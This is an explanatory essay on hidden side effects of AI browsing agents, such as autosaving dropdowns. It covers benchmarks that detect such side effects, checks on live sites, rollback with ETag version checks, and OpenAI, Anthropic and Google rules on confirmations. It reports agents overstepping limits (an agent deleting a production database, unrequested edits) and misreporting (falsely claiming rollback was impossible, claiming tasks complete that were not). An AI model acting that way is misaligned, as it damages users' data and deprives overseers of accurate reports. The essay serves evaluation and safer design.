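*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies every database table before and after a run and matches rows by their identifiers. A row found only in the later copy was added, one found only in the earlier copy was deleted, and one whose values differ between the copies was modified. The comparison ignores fields that vary from run to run, such as the time of the last update. This is sensible in a benchmark, but it could miss a write in which a page sends an unchanged value back to the server, because the update time may be the only part of the record that changes.

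A checker can easily tell what the agent changed in a benchmark, because each run has its own copy of the data and nobody else can change it. On a live site, other people can edit the same data, and comparing copies from before and after the run may not show who made each change. If the agent changes the department from Sales to Finance and a colleague then changes it to Logistics, the comparison shows a single change from Sales to Logistics, and a checker that attributes it to the colleague misses the agent's edit.

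### When the stored value matches

On the employee page, the agent selected Finance and then Sales again, so the department is the same before and after the run. D is therefore empty for this field, and the formula detects no side effect. It gives a different result for other records on the same site.

| What the checker examines | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Department in the employee's record | No difference |
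| Audit log | Two edits |
| Log of outgoing mail | One email to payroll |
| Approval of the pay rise | Two signatures missing |

The logs contain both edits because a log normally only gains entries, so the second edit doesn't erase the record of the first. But in this example the audit log records the changes of department, not the approval that restarted as a result, and the missing signatures appear only in the approval's own data. A checker therefore needs both the event logs and the data, including linked records.

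Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, also distinguish a record of every write from the net difference between two states. In their example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after a change) adds a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice confirms that it is marked as paid but doesn't reveal the notification.

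EffectMatch runs the operation inside a database transaction, so the database can still cancel all of it. The system collects every write, including those made by triggers, and compares them with a list that the application approved beforehand. If the two differ, it cancels everything. In 27 test runs on three database tasks, its developers used triggers to add a write, drop a row or alter a value. EffectMatch rejected all 27, whereas a rule that inspected only the submitted command could not detect the changes.

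A browsing agent can't hold a website's transaction open like this. For systems it doesn't control, EffectMatch can only classify the outcome afterwards as matching the approval, differing from it or indeterminate. On the employee page, if the checker can't see the approval or the mail log, the correct finding is "indeterminate", not "nothing changed".

### How benchmarks check for collateral damage

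AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to test whether agents cause damage outside their task. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with 101 database tables and 750 tasks. Hand-written tests examine the database at the end of each run. In a task about requesting payments from colleagues, for example, they check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request.

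These tests can miss duplicate writes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last write in each. The tests passed six runs in which this left a duplicate, either a second payment request or a song added twice to a queue, because they didn't count the new records. Adding one count check for each of the two kinds of task caught all six.

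Agents sometimes send the same request twice without being prompted to. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 runs created a payment request. Of these, 29 sent the same request twice, and 6 of those 29 left two identical requests in the database. The runs are too old to measure what current agents can do, and 1,277 of the 8,190 passed.

The same audit explains why WorkArena's checks on ServiceNow forms passed runs that filled in extra fields. A script in the page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. Checking the flag after every entry helped only partly, because a text field fires its change event when it loses focus. If the agent filled in the extra field last, the flag wasn't set until the agent clicked Submit, just before the new page cleared it. Storing the flag outside the page fixed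 the problem. A tool that monitors hidden writes should likewise keep its evidence outside the page.

*Agent-Diff* is stricter and fails a run unless every change in the database matches an expected change or involves an ignored field. Its 224 tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Without documentation, the nine models tested, all now old, passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to the evaluation, so a similar comparison of the employee page would miss the email to payroll.

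A clean comparison after one run is also weak evidence that the next run will be clean. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using checks that reject wrong, missing and extra changes. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts but passed all 20 on only 47.5% of the tasks.

The agents in these tests mostly worked through programming interfaces. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested browsing agents on seven websites they hosted themselves. Each of the 519 tasks lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that also marks a sixth message fails.

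The researchers made the sites harder to use by adding decoys, errors and false confirmations. In about 330 of 3,114 runs (11%) on these altered sites, agents that could read the page's structure made every required change but also broke a rule about protected data. The rate on ordinary sites may well be lower, because some of the decoys were meant to cause such mistakes.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents leave behind when they fail. It compared the state of Windows programs before and after 28 office and medical workflows, running each model once per workflow. The table shows the results with instructions written by experts.

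| Model | Correct result | Failed without damage | Invalid result or unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 did no damage but completed almost nothing. The last column somewhat overstates side effects because it includes runs in which the agent only returned a wrong value. In one of the more serious cases, an agent reported successfully adding a dental patient, but the database contained the wrong insurance number.

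Two other benchmarks track events beneath the interface. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten websites that record each meaningful step, such as opening a message or adding a reaction, across 1,800 tasks. In one run, the agent UI-TARS added a thumbs-up to a message and then removed it. The two writes left no net change, as on the employee page, but the website recorded both. A real chat service might have notified the message's author before the agent removed the reaction.

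*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) determines success on 152 tasks entirely from the events that its mock sites log. One agent reported finishing every task, but according to the logs, it had completed only 59%. The success conditions specify which events must occur, so an extra, unwanted event generally doesn't fail a run. A test for hidden writes could use the same kind of log but fail any run that contains an unlisted write event.

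### Checking a live site

A user of an ordinary website can't copy its database, so the checker has to record the relevant pages before the run and then collect whatever evidence the site and browser provide.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Page reloaded in a fresh session | Values that differ from those recorded earlier | Edits that the agent reversed |
| Version history | Earlier versions, often with author and time | Changes outside that document |
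| Activity or audit log | Edits, deletions and changes to settings | Events that the site doesn't log or show to the user |
| Sent mail | Messages sent from the user's mailbox | Notifications sent from the site's own address |
| Drafts folders and lists | Half-written messages, empty invoices | Text that an autosave overwrote |
| The agent's request log | Write requests, with their time and the server's status code | What the server did in response |

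The fresh session matters because the agent's own page may show a value that the server never saved, or not show one that it did save. Yin and colleagues tested a related problem, using responses that falsely reported success when the server's data hadn't changed. Agents failed 70% of these runs, often because they declared the task finished without rereading the data. The checker should close the agent's browser completely before reloading, since closing a page can trigger a final save. Checking from a second account can also help, because some systems show a draft to the account editing it and the live record to everyone else.

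The check must not change anything either. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading program reset the database, replayed the correct solution and never restored the state the agent had left. If someone graded a failed run twice, the second database check could pass because the first grading had left the correct solution in place. On a live site, a checker that opens messages to see whether the agent read them will mark them all as read, so it is safer to look at the message list.

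The audit log records the agent's edits under the manager's name, so the agent's request log is most useful for telling which edits the agent caused. If the request log contains a PATCH at 10:14:09 and the audit log has an edit at the same second, the agent almost certainly caused that edit. The request log should come from a tool that also captures beacons and requests sent as pages close, and it needs protection because requests can contain passwords and personal data.

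Even the request log is incomplete. For the employee page, it shows two successful PATCH requests but not the email or the restarted approval. The email won't be in the manager's Sent folder either, because the site sent it. If the manager can't open the audit log or the approval, someone with more access has to check them.

### Restoring, compensating and what nobody can recall

The remedy for a side effect the checker has found depends on the kind of effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context (the information it has accumulated) from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some changes in the world. A tool that rolls back only the context after a mistake can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of a write that still exists on the server.

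Some sites can restore an earlier version of a shared document, which brings back a paragraph that the agent deleted. Databases can similarly be restored from backups. Kaya and colleagues ran 22 typical mistakes on four database systems and found that the vendors' minimum backup arrangements recovered every lost row that the study protected. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore.

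An agent's claim that something can't be undone also needs checking. Kaya and colleagues recount a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback then restored the data.

If no earlier version is available, or restoring it would remove too much, the user can make a compensating edit, a new change that counteracts the old one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds on the saga pattern, an established method in database design that splits a long operation into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. For example, cancelling a trip might mean cancelling the hotel and then the flight. According to the paper, some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating step.

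A compensating edit can set off the site's rules again, and Zhang and colleagues therefore require new approval for any compensation.

| Side effect | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted paragraph in a shared document | Restore the earlier version | Colleagues may have read the damaged text |
| Changed department | Edit it back | Log entries, emails, a restarted approval |
| Empty invoice | Delete or void it | Possibly a gap in the numbering |
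| Message marked as read | Mark it as unread | Any read receipt already sent |
| Email to payroll | Send a correction | The first email, and anything payroll did because of it |
| Lost signatures | Ask the approvers to sign again | The delay |

The last two rows describe the employee page after the agent selected Sales again. Restoring the department would do nothing, because it already has the right value. The manager can't restore the signatures, because they belong to other people.

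Users may therefore expect an undo button to reverse more than it does. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that software preview which steps it would reverse and mark the effects that it can't compensate for automatically. Without such a preview, a user who sees the old department on the screen may assume that the undo reversed everything.

Sites could make more actions reversible. Gmail's "Undo Send" works by delaying each message for a few seconds. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests extending this principle to other systems that agents use. Each write would either stay tentative until someone confirmed it or come with a way to compensate for it. Each request would also carry an identifier for the agent's task, so that the system could revert all of the task's effects together. Few systems for agents offer any undo so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that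 keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Protecting someone else's later edit

An automatic restore can overwrite changes that people have made since the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent moves an employee from Sales to Finance at 10:14. At 10:40, a colleague in HR notices the error and moves her to Logistics, where she is due to start. At 11:05, a cleanup tool finds the agent's edit in the log and writes "Sales" back into the record, which erases the colleague's correction and puts the employee in the wrong department again.

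Restoring a whole earlier version is riskier than editing one field because it also discards later changes to every other field. It would remove the colleague's new phone number along with the wrong department.

HTTP includes a version check that can prevent this. When a server sends a record, it can add an ETag header, a string that identifies the record's current version. A program that wants to change the record sends that string back in an If-Match header. The server makes the change only if the record still has that version, and otherwise returns status code 412 ("precondition failed"). In the invented example, the requests would look like this:

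```
10:14  agent      department = Finance                    now "v8"
10:40  colleague  department = Logistics                  now "v9"
11:05  cleanup    department = Sales, If-Match: "v8"      412
```

The cleanup tool has to send the ETag of the version that the agent's own edit produced. If it fetches the record just before the restore and sends that ETag, "v9", the check will succeed and the server will overwrite the colleague's edit. After a 412, the tool should leave the record alone and show a person both changes.

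An ETag usually covers the whole record, so an edit that doesn't conflict with the restore, such as a new phone number, would also block it. Someone would then have to spend a minute checking, but losing a correction could do much more harm. The ETag check doesn't cover linked records, such as an approval that has moved to its next step in the meantime.

The method works only if the server supports the If-Match header, and some servers ignore it. A browsing agent also has little control over headers, because the page's own script writes the requests. An interception tool could add If-Match to them. Without such a tool, the agent can reload the record before editing and check that it still holds the value the agent left there, but a colleague may still save a change in the seconds between the check and the edit.

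## Rules for agents: when to refrain, ask and report

Avoiding a stray edit is better than repairing it, since repairs are often incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about their agents' side effects. These rules mostly cover actions that look consequential, such as buying or sending, and work less well on pages that save changes automatically.

### Developers' rules on side effects

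OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user, including which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Within that scope, the agent should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". The examples include sending emails, deleting files and "modifying external documents (e.g., via POST requests)", so an autosaved edit counts. The agent should prefer steps that it can easily reverse itself over steps that the user would have to reverse. It must ask before going beyond the scope, even if the extra action seems to be in the user's best interest.

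OpenAI added these rules in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to them in later updates, the latest from August 2026. The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how well the models follow it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to point out, but not necessarily fix, other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix. Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. But it shouldn't check in more often than necessary during simple tasks.

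Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that the user can choose between. In the newer side panel's manual mode, Claude asks for approval before each action. In automatic mode, the default in that panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks unsafe ones and asks only when needed. The third mode skips approvals and automatic checks. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or delete anything permanently.

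Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes a safety system that can allow a proposed action, block it or require the user's confirmation. The system's categories of action include payments, messages, and changes to health, financial or government records. Developers can switch some categories off, but according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the terms of use forbid them to bypass a confirmation that Google requires. The card also states that the model may click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form during ordinary use.

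### How OpenAI tested confirmations

OpenAI released Operator, a browsing agent, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI first tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, which were harder to reverse or potentially serious, the model emailed the wrong person, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, ordered the wrong food, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

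OpenAI then trained the model to ask the user "before finalizing actions that affect the state of the world". In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that this reduced risk by about 90%, but didn't show how it calculated the figure. On some sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that a new version of Operator, built on its o3 model, asked for confirmation in 94% of cases on the same test, including all the financial transactions.

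These percentages cover only actions that OpenAI had already classed as risky, so a dropdown that saves silently wouldn't lower the score. They also measure whether the model asked, not whether users read the question and caught the mistake. Two of the five serious mistakes involved email labels, which most mail programs change as soon as they are clicked, so there is no later "Submit" step at which the model could ask.

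OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT. The company's more recent advice on confirmations, in its developer guide *Computer use*, sorts actions into three levels.

| What the agent must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Deleting data, changing who can see a file, sending or submitting something, paying |
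| Rely on approval in the original request | Signing in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files |

### When the write comes before the question

All of this depends on asking before the write, and Google's guide shows how that can fail. Its sample instruction for developers tells the model to prepare a consequential action first, by navigating to the page and filling in the form or typing the message, and to ask for confirmation only just before a final click such as "Send" or "Submit". If an action isn't in one of the listed categories, the model should go ahead without asking. OpenAI similarly advises agents to complete as much of the task as possible and ask immediately before the risky step.

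This order works well on a page with an ordinary Save button, because the user can check the completed form and has to answer only one question. On the employee page, however, filling in the form saves the change. The page has no final button to stop at, and payroll has already received its email by the time the agent asks. If the manager then says no, the agent can only leave the change in place or make another one.

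Google's risk categories don't clearly cover a change of department, which is neither a payment nor a health, financial or government record. Its safety system can require confirmation for any proposed action, and in one example in the guide it does so for a click on a checkbox, so it could handle the problem in principle. But it would need some evidence that using the control saves a change.

OpenAI makes one exception that fits autosave much better. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmitting it, so the agent must ask before it types, not just before it submits. The same reasoning applies to saving, since a page that can send text as the agent types can also store it. But the exception covers only sensitive data, and selecting "Finance" in a company's own system doesn't share anything with an outsider.

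In Anthropic's manual mode, the agent would need the manager's approval before making the selection. But the request would be to choose an option in a dropdown, perhaps with no hint that the page saves the choice, and the manager would probably approve it. If the manager had chosen "Allow all for this website" earlier, the request might not appear.

When a task requires a change, the agent can list the values it intends to enter and ask for approval before it touches the form. As with Google's method, the user gets one question, but early enough to prevent the write. A read-only task has no change to confirm, so its rules should mainly keep the agent away from controls that might save data.

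### Six rules for a read-only task

The developers' principles and the ways in which pages save data suggest the following rules:

1. Look for the information on view pages, in lists and in exports before opening anything editable.
2. Treat an editable field as live until there is evidence that it isn't.
3. Don't select an option, flip a switch or type text just to see what happens.
4. Stop at the first unexpected write.
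5. Don't repair the write silently.
6. Report what changed and what may have changed.

View pages come first because a misplaced click there usually does little. An exported list is safer still because changes to the file don't affect the site, but current policies can make exports harder to use. Google's sample instruction requires permission to download a file, and Anthropic requires approval for downloads even on a site where the user has allowed all actions. Neither specifically requires permission to select an option in a dropdown. Downloads warrant care for reasons such as malware, but a user who wants a read-only task done should consider approving the export at the start.

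Treating fields as live resembles OpenAI's rule for tests that a model should act as though side effects are real even if it is probably in a simulation. An agent could stop treating fields as live if a notice on the page or the company's own instructions made clear that the form saves only on request. Neither a visible Save button nor the absence of a "Saved" message after an earlier edit is enough evidence. OpenAI also recommends dry runs before irreversible steps, but an autosaving page saves even a trial selection, so a dry run would need a test record or a separate copy of the site.

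The ban on experimental selections still allows an agent to open a dropdown and read its options if the accessibility tree doesn't already list them. The agent should then close the list with Escape, without using the arrow keys. Opening the list carries some risk, but much less than selecting an option. If further options appear only after a selection, the agent should say so in its answer and leave the current selection unchanged.

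An unexpected write shows that the agent was wrong about how the page works, and similar controls may well save too. The agent should also avoid pressing Back, reloading or closing the tab, since any of these can send another edit. Even after the agent stops, a timer may save text left in a field while it waits for instructions, so a tool that can block requests should start doing so immediately.

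An agent that silently repairs an unrequested write makes a second one, which has its own risks and removes the most visible sign that anything went wrong. OpenAI's rule on scope excludes such repairs even if the agent means well. Leaving the error in place can also do harm, for example if payroll runs in ten minutes, so the agent should contact the user immediately rather than at the end of the task. The user can authorise some repairs in advance, such as marking a message as unread after the agent has opened it, but the agent should still report them.

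The report should name the record, the old and new values and the time of the change, and state which consequences the agent couldn't check. It should also list any editable fields that the agent used without seeing a save, because the agent often can't tell whether one happened. The agent should say "nothing changed" only if someone has compared the site's data before and after. Otherwise, it should say that it saw no sign of a change. Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. An agent that wrongly believes it changed nothing isn't lying when it says so, but it still misleads the user.

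A user or developer could write these rules into the task's scope. OpenAI recommends recording scopes in a semi-structured format that software can check and enforce. This invented example uses the field names that it suggests:

```
allowed_tools:       open pages, scroll, search, read lists
tool_constraints:    no typing or selecting in employee records
latest_time:         11:00
max_cost:            0
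additional_details:  If the page saves anything, stop and tell me.
                     Don't change it back without asking.
```

### The employee page under these rules

The manager asks which departments the employee could move to. The agent opens her page, finds the "Department" dropdown and reads its options in the accessibility tree. It doesn't select Finance to see whether more options appear. The browser loads the page with a GET and sends no PATCH, and the pay rise keeps its two signatures. The agent lists the departments and says that selecting one might reveal more options, but that it hasn't tried this because the page may save the selection.

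If the tree doesn't contain the options, the agent opens the list briefly or looks for a directory of departments elsewhere on the site. If neither works, it asks the manager. The manager may know the answer, or may prefer to ask HR rather than risk a transfer.

Now suppose that the agent breaks the rules and selects Finance at 10:14:09. A tool that monitors requests reports the PATCH, and the agent stops. It sends the manager this message:

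> While looking for departments, I changed this employee's department from Sales to Finance at 10:14, and the page saved the change. I have not changed it back. The change may have sent notifications or affected pending approvals, which I can't see. Should I set the department back to Sales?

Stopping doesn't bring back the signatures, which the first PATCH removed, and it leaves the wrong department in the record until the manager replies. In this case, silently selecting Sales again at once would have corrected the department a few minutes sooner. Its only side effect would have been one more audit log entry, because the hourly limit prevents a second email.

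The manager learns of the problem from the message and can tell payroll to ignore the email and ask the approvers to sign again that morning. If the agent repaired the change without telling anyone, the pay rise would be delayed and nobody would know why. The agent also couldn't have known about the hourly limit, and on another site the second change might have sent a second email or restarted another process. The agent shouldn't write to payroll itself, since the manager hasn't asked it to contact anyone.

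The agent can take these later steps only if it learns of the save. An agent that works only from screenshots might see no sign of the PATCH. It could still report that it had selected Finance and then Sales in an editable field, which would give the manager enough information to check the audit log.

### Do people read the prompts?

A common objection to rules like these is that users who are asked too often will start approving everything. OpenAI warns that confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Anthropic's automatic mode reduces the number of prompts, but Anthropic advises users to stay close, or switch back to manual approval, when money, messages or important files are involved. Neither company's document gives figures on how often users approve a prompt without reading it.

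The objection is a strong argument against asking before every action that might write. If an agent asked about everything WebOperator's rule flags, most of its questions would be unnecessary, and it still wouldn't ask about the dropdown.

The six rules avoid most of this because they require the agent to refrain, which needs no approval. The agent asks only if it can't find the information without touching an editable field, or if something has already gone wrong. OpenAI advises agents to group several clearly defined actions into one confirmation question, and to explain the risk and how the change will happen. "Select Finance?" sounds harmless, so the agent should instead ask the manager, "This page may save the selection immediately, which would transfer the employee. Should I try it?"

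Even a careful reader may lack the knowledge to judge a prompt. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed non-technical users, technical users and people who deploy agents professionally about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands, browse and change files. Participants of all technical backgrounds could name security or privacy as a concern but struggled to explain what the agent could access or what might remain on the computer afterwards. They consistently wanted to learn after a task what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why, and not only be warned beforehand.

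That supports the duty to report, though an interview study shows what people want, not whether they would read a report every day. Peng and Li also built AgentTrace, a prototype that displays the agent's actions, the resources it touched and any lasting side effects. Their scenario-based evaluation suggests that the display helps people understand what an agent did and spot problems. For ordinary read-only tasks, a line or two about possible changes is probably better than a full timeline, because users can learn to skip long reports just as they learn to click through prompts.

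### Searches, filters and proportion

Another objection is that strict rules would block ordinary work. A search box is an editable field, and a filter is often a dropdown. An agent that refused to use either would be nearly useless on a site with 10,000 records.

The response should therefore depend on how likely the action is to write, how easily someone could reverse the effect and who would suffer from it. As a rough guide, an agent can go ahead if

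p × H < C

where p is the probability that the action causes a write, H is the harm if it does, and C is the cost of not trying, such as the time the user needs to answer a question. The figures below are invented and measure harm and cost in minutes of people's time.

| Action | p | H | p × H | C | Who is affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an employee | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | Hardly anyone | Go ahead |
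| Filter the user's own ticket list | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | The user | Go ahead, then restore and mention it |
| Filter a view that the team shares | 30% | 40 | 12 | 1 | Colleagues | Count without the filter, or ask |
| Select a department in a record | 10% | 60 | 6 | 1 | The employee, payroll, approvers | Don't select; ask if necessary |

Filtering the user's own list is more likely to save something than selecting a department, but only the filter is worth trying. A saved filter affects nobody else and is quick to reset, provided the agent notes the original setting and reports the change. Users who allow filtering at the start of a task also authorise the agent to restore the filter, so the reset isn't a silent repair.

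An agent can't know these numbers precisely, and adding up minutes hides who gains and who loses unfairly. The manager saves a minute if the agent tries the dropdown, but if the dropdown saves the selection, most of the harm falls on the approvers and the employee. An agent should therefore be stricter when its action would affect other people, and strictest when nobody could reverse the effect, as with an email. OpenAI's three levels of confirmation make similar distinctions, but they depend on the type of action. A rule for hidden writes must also depend on what the particular page does in response to the action.
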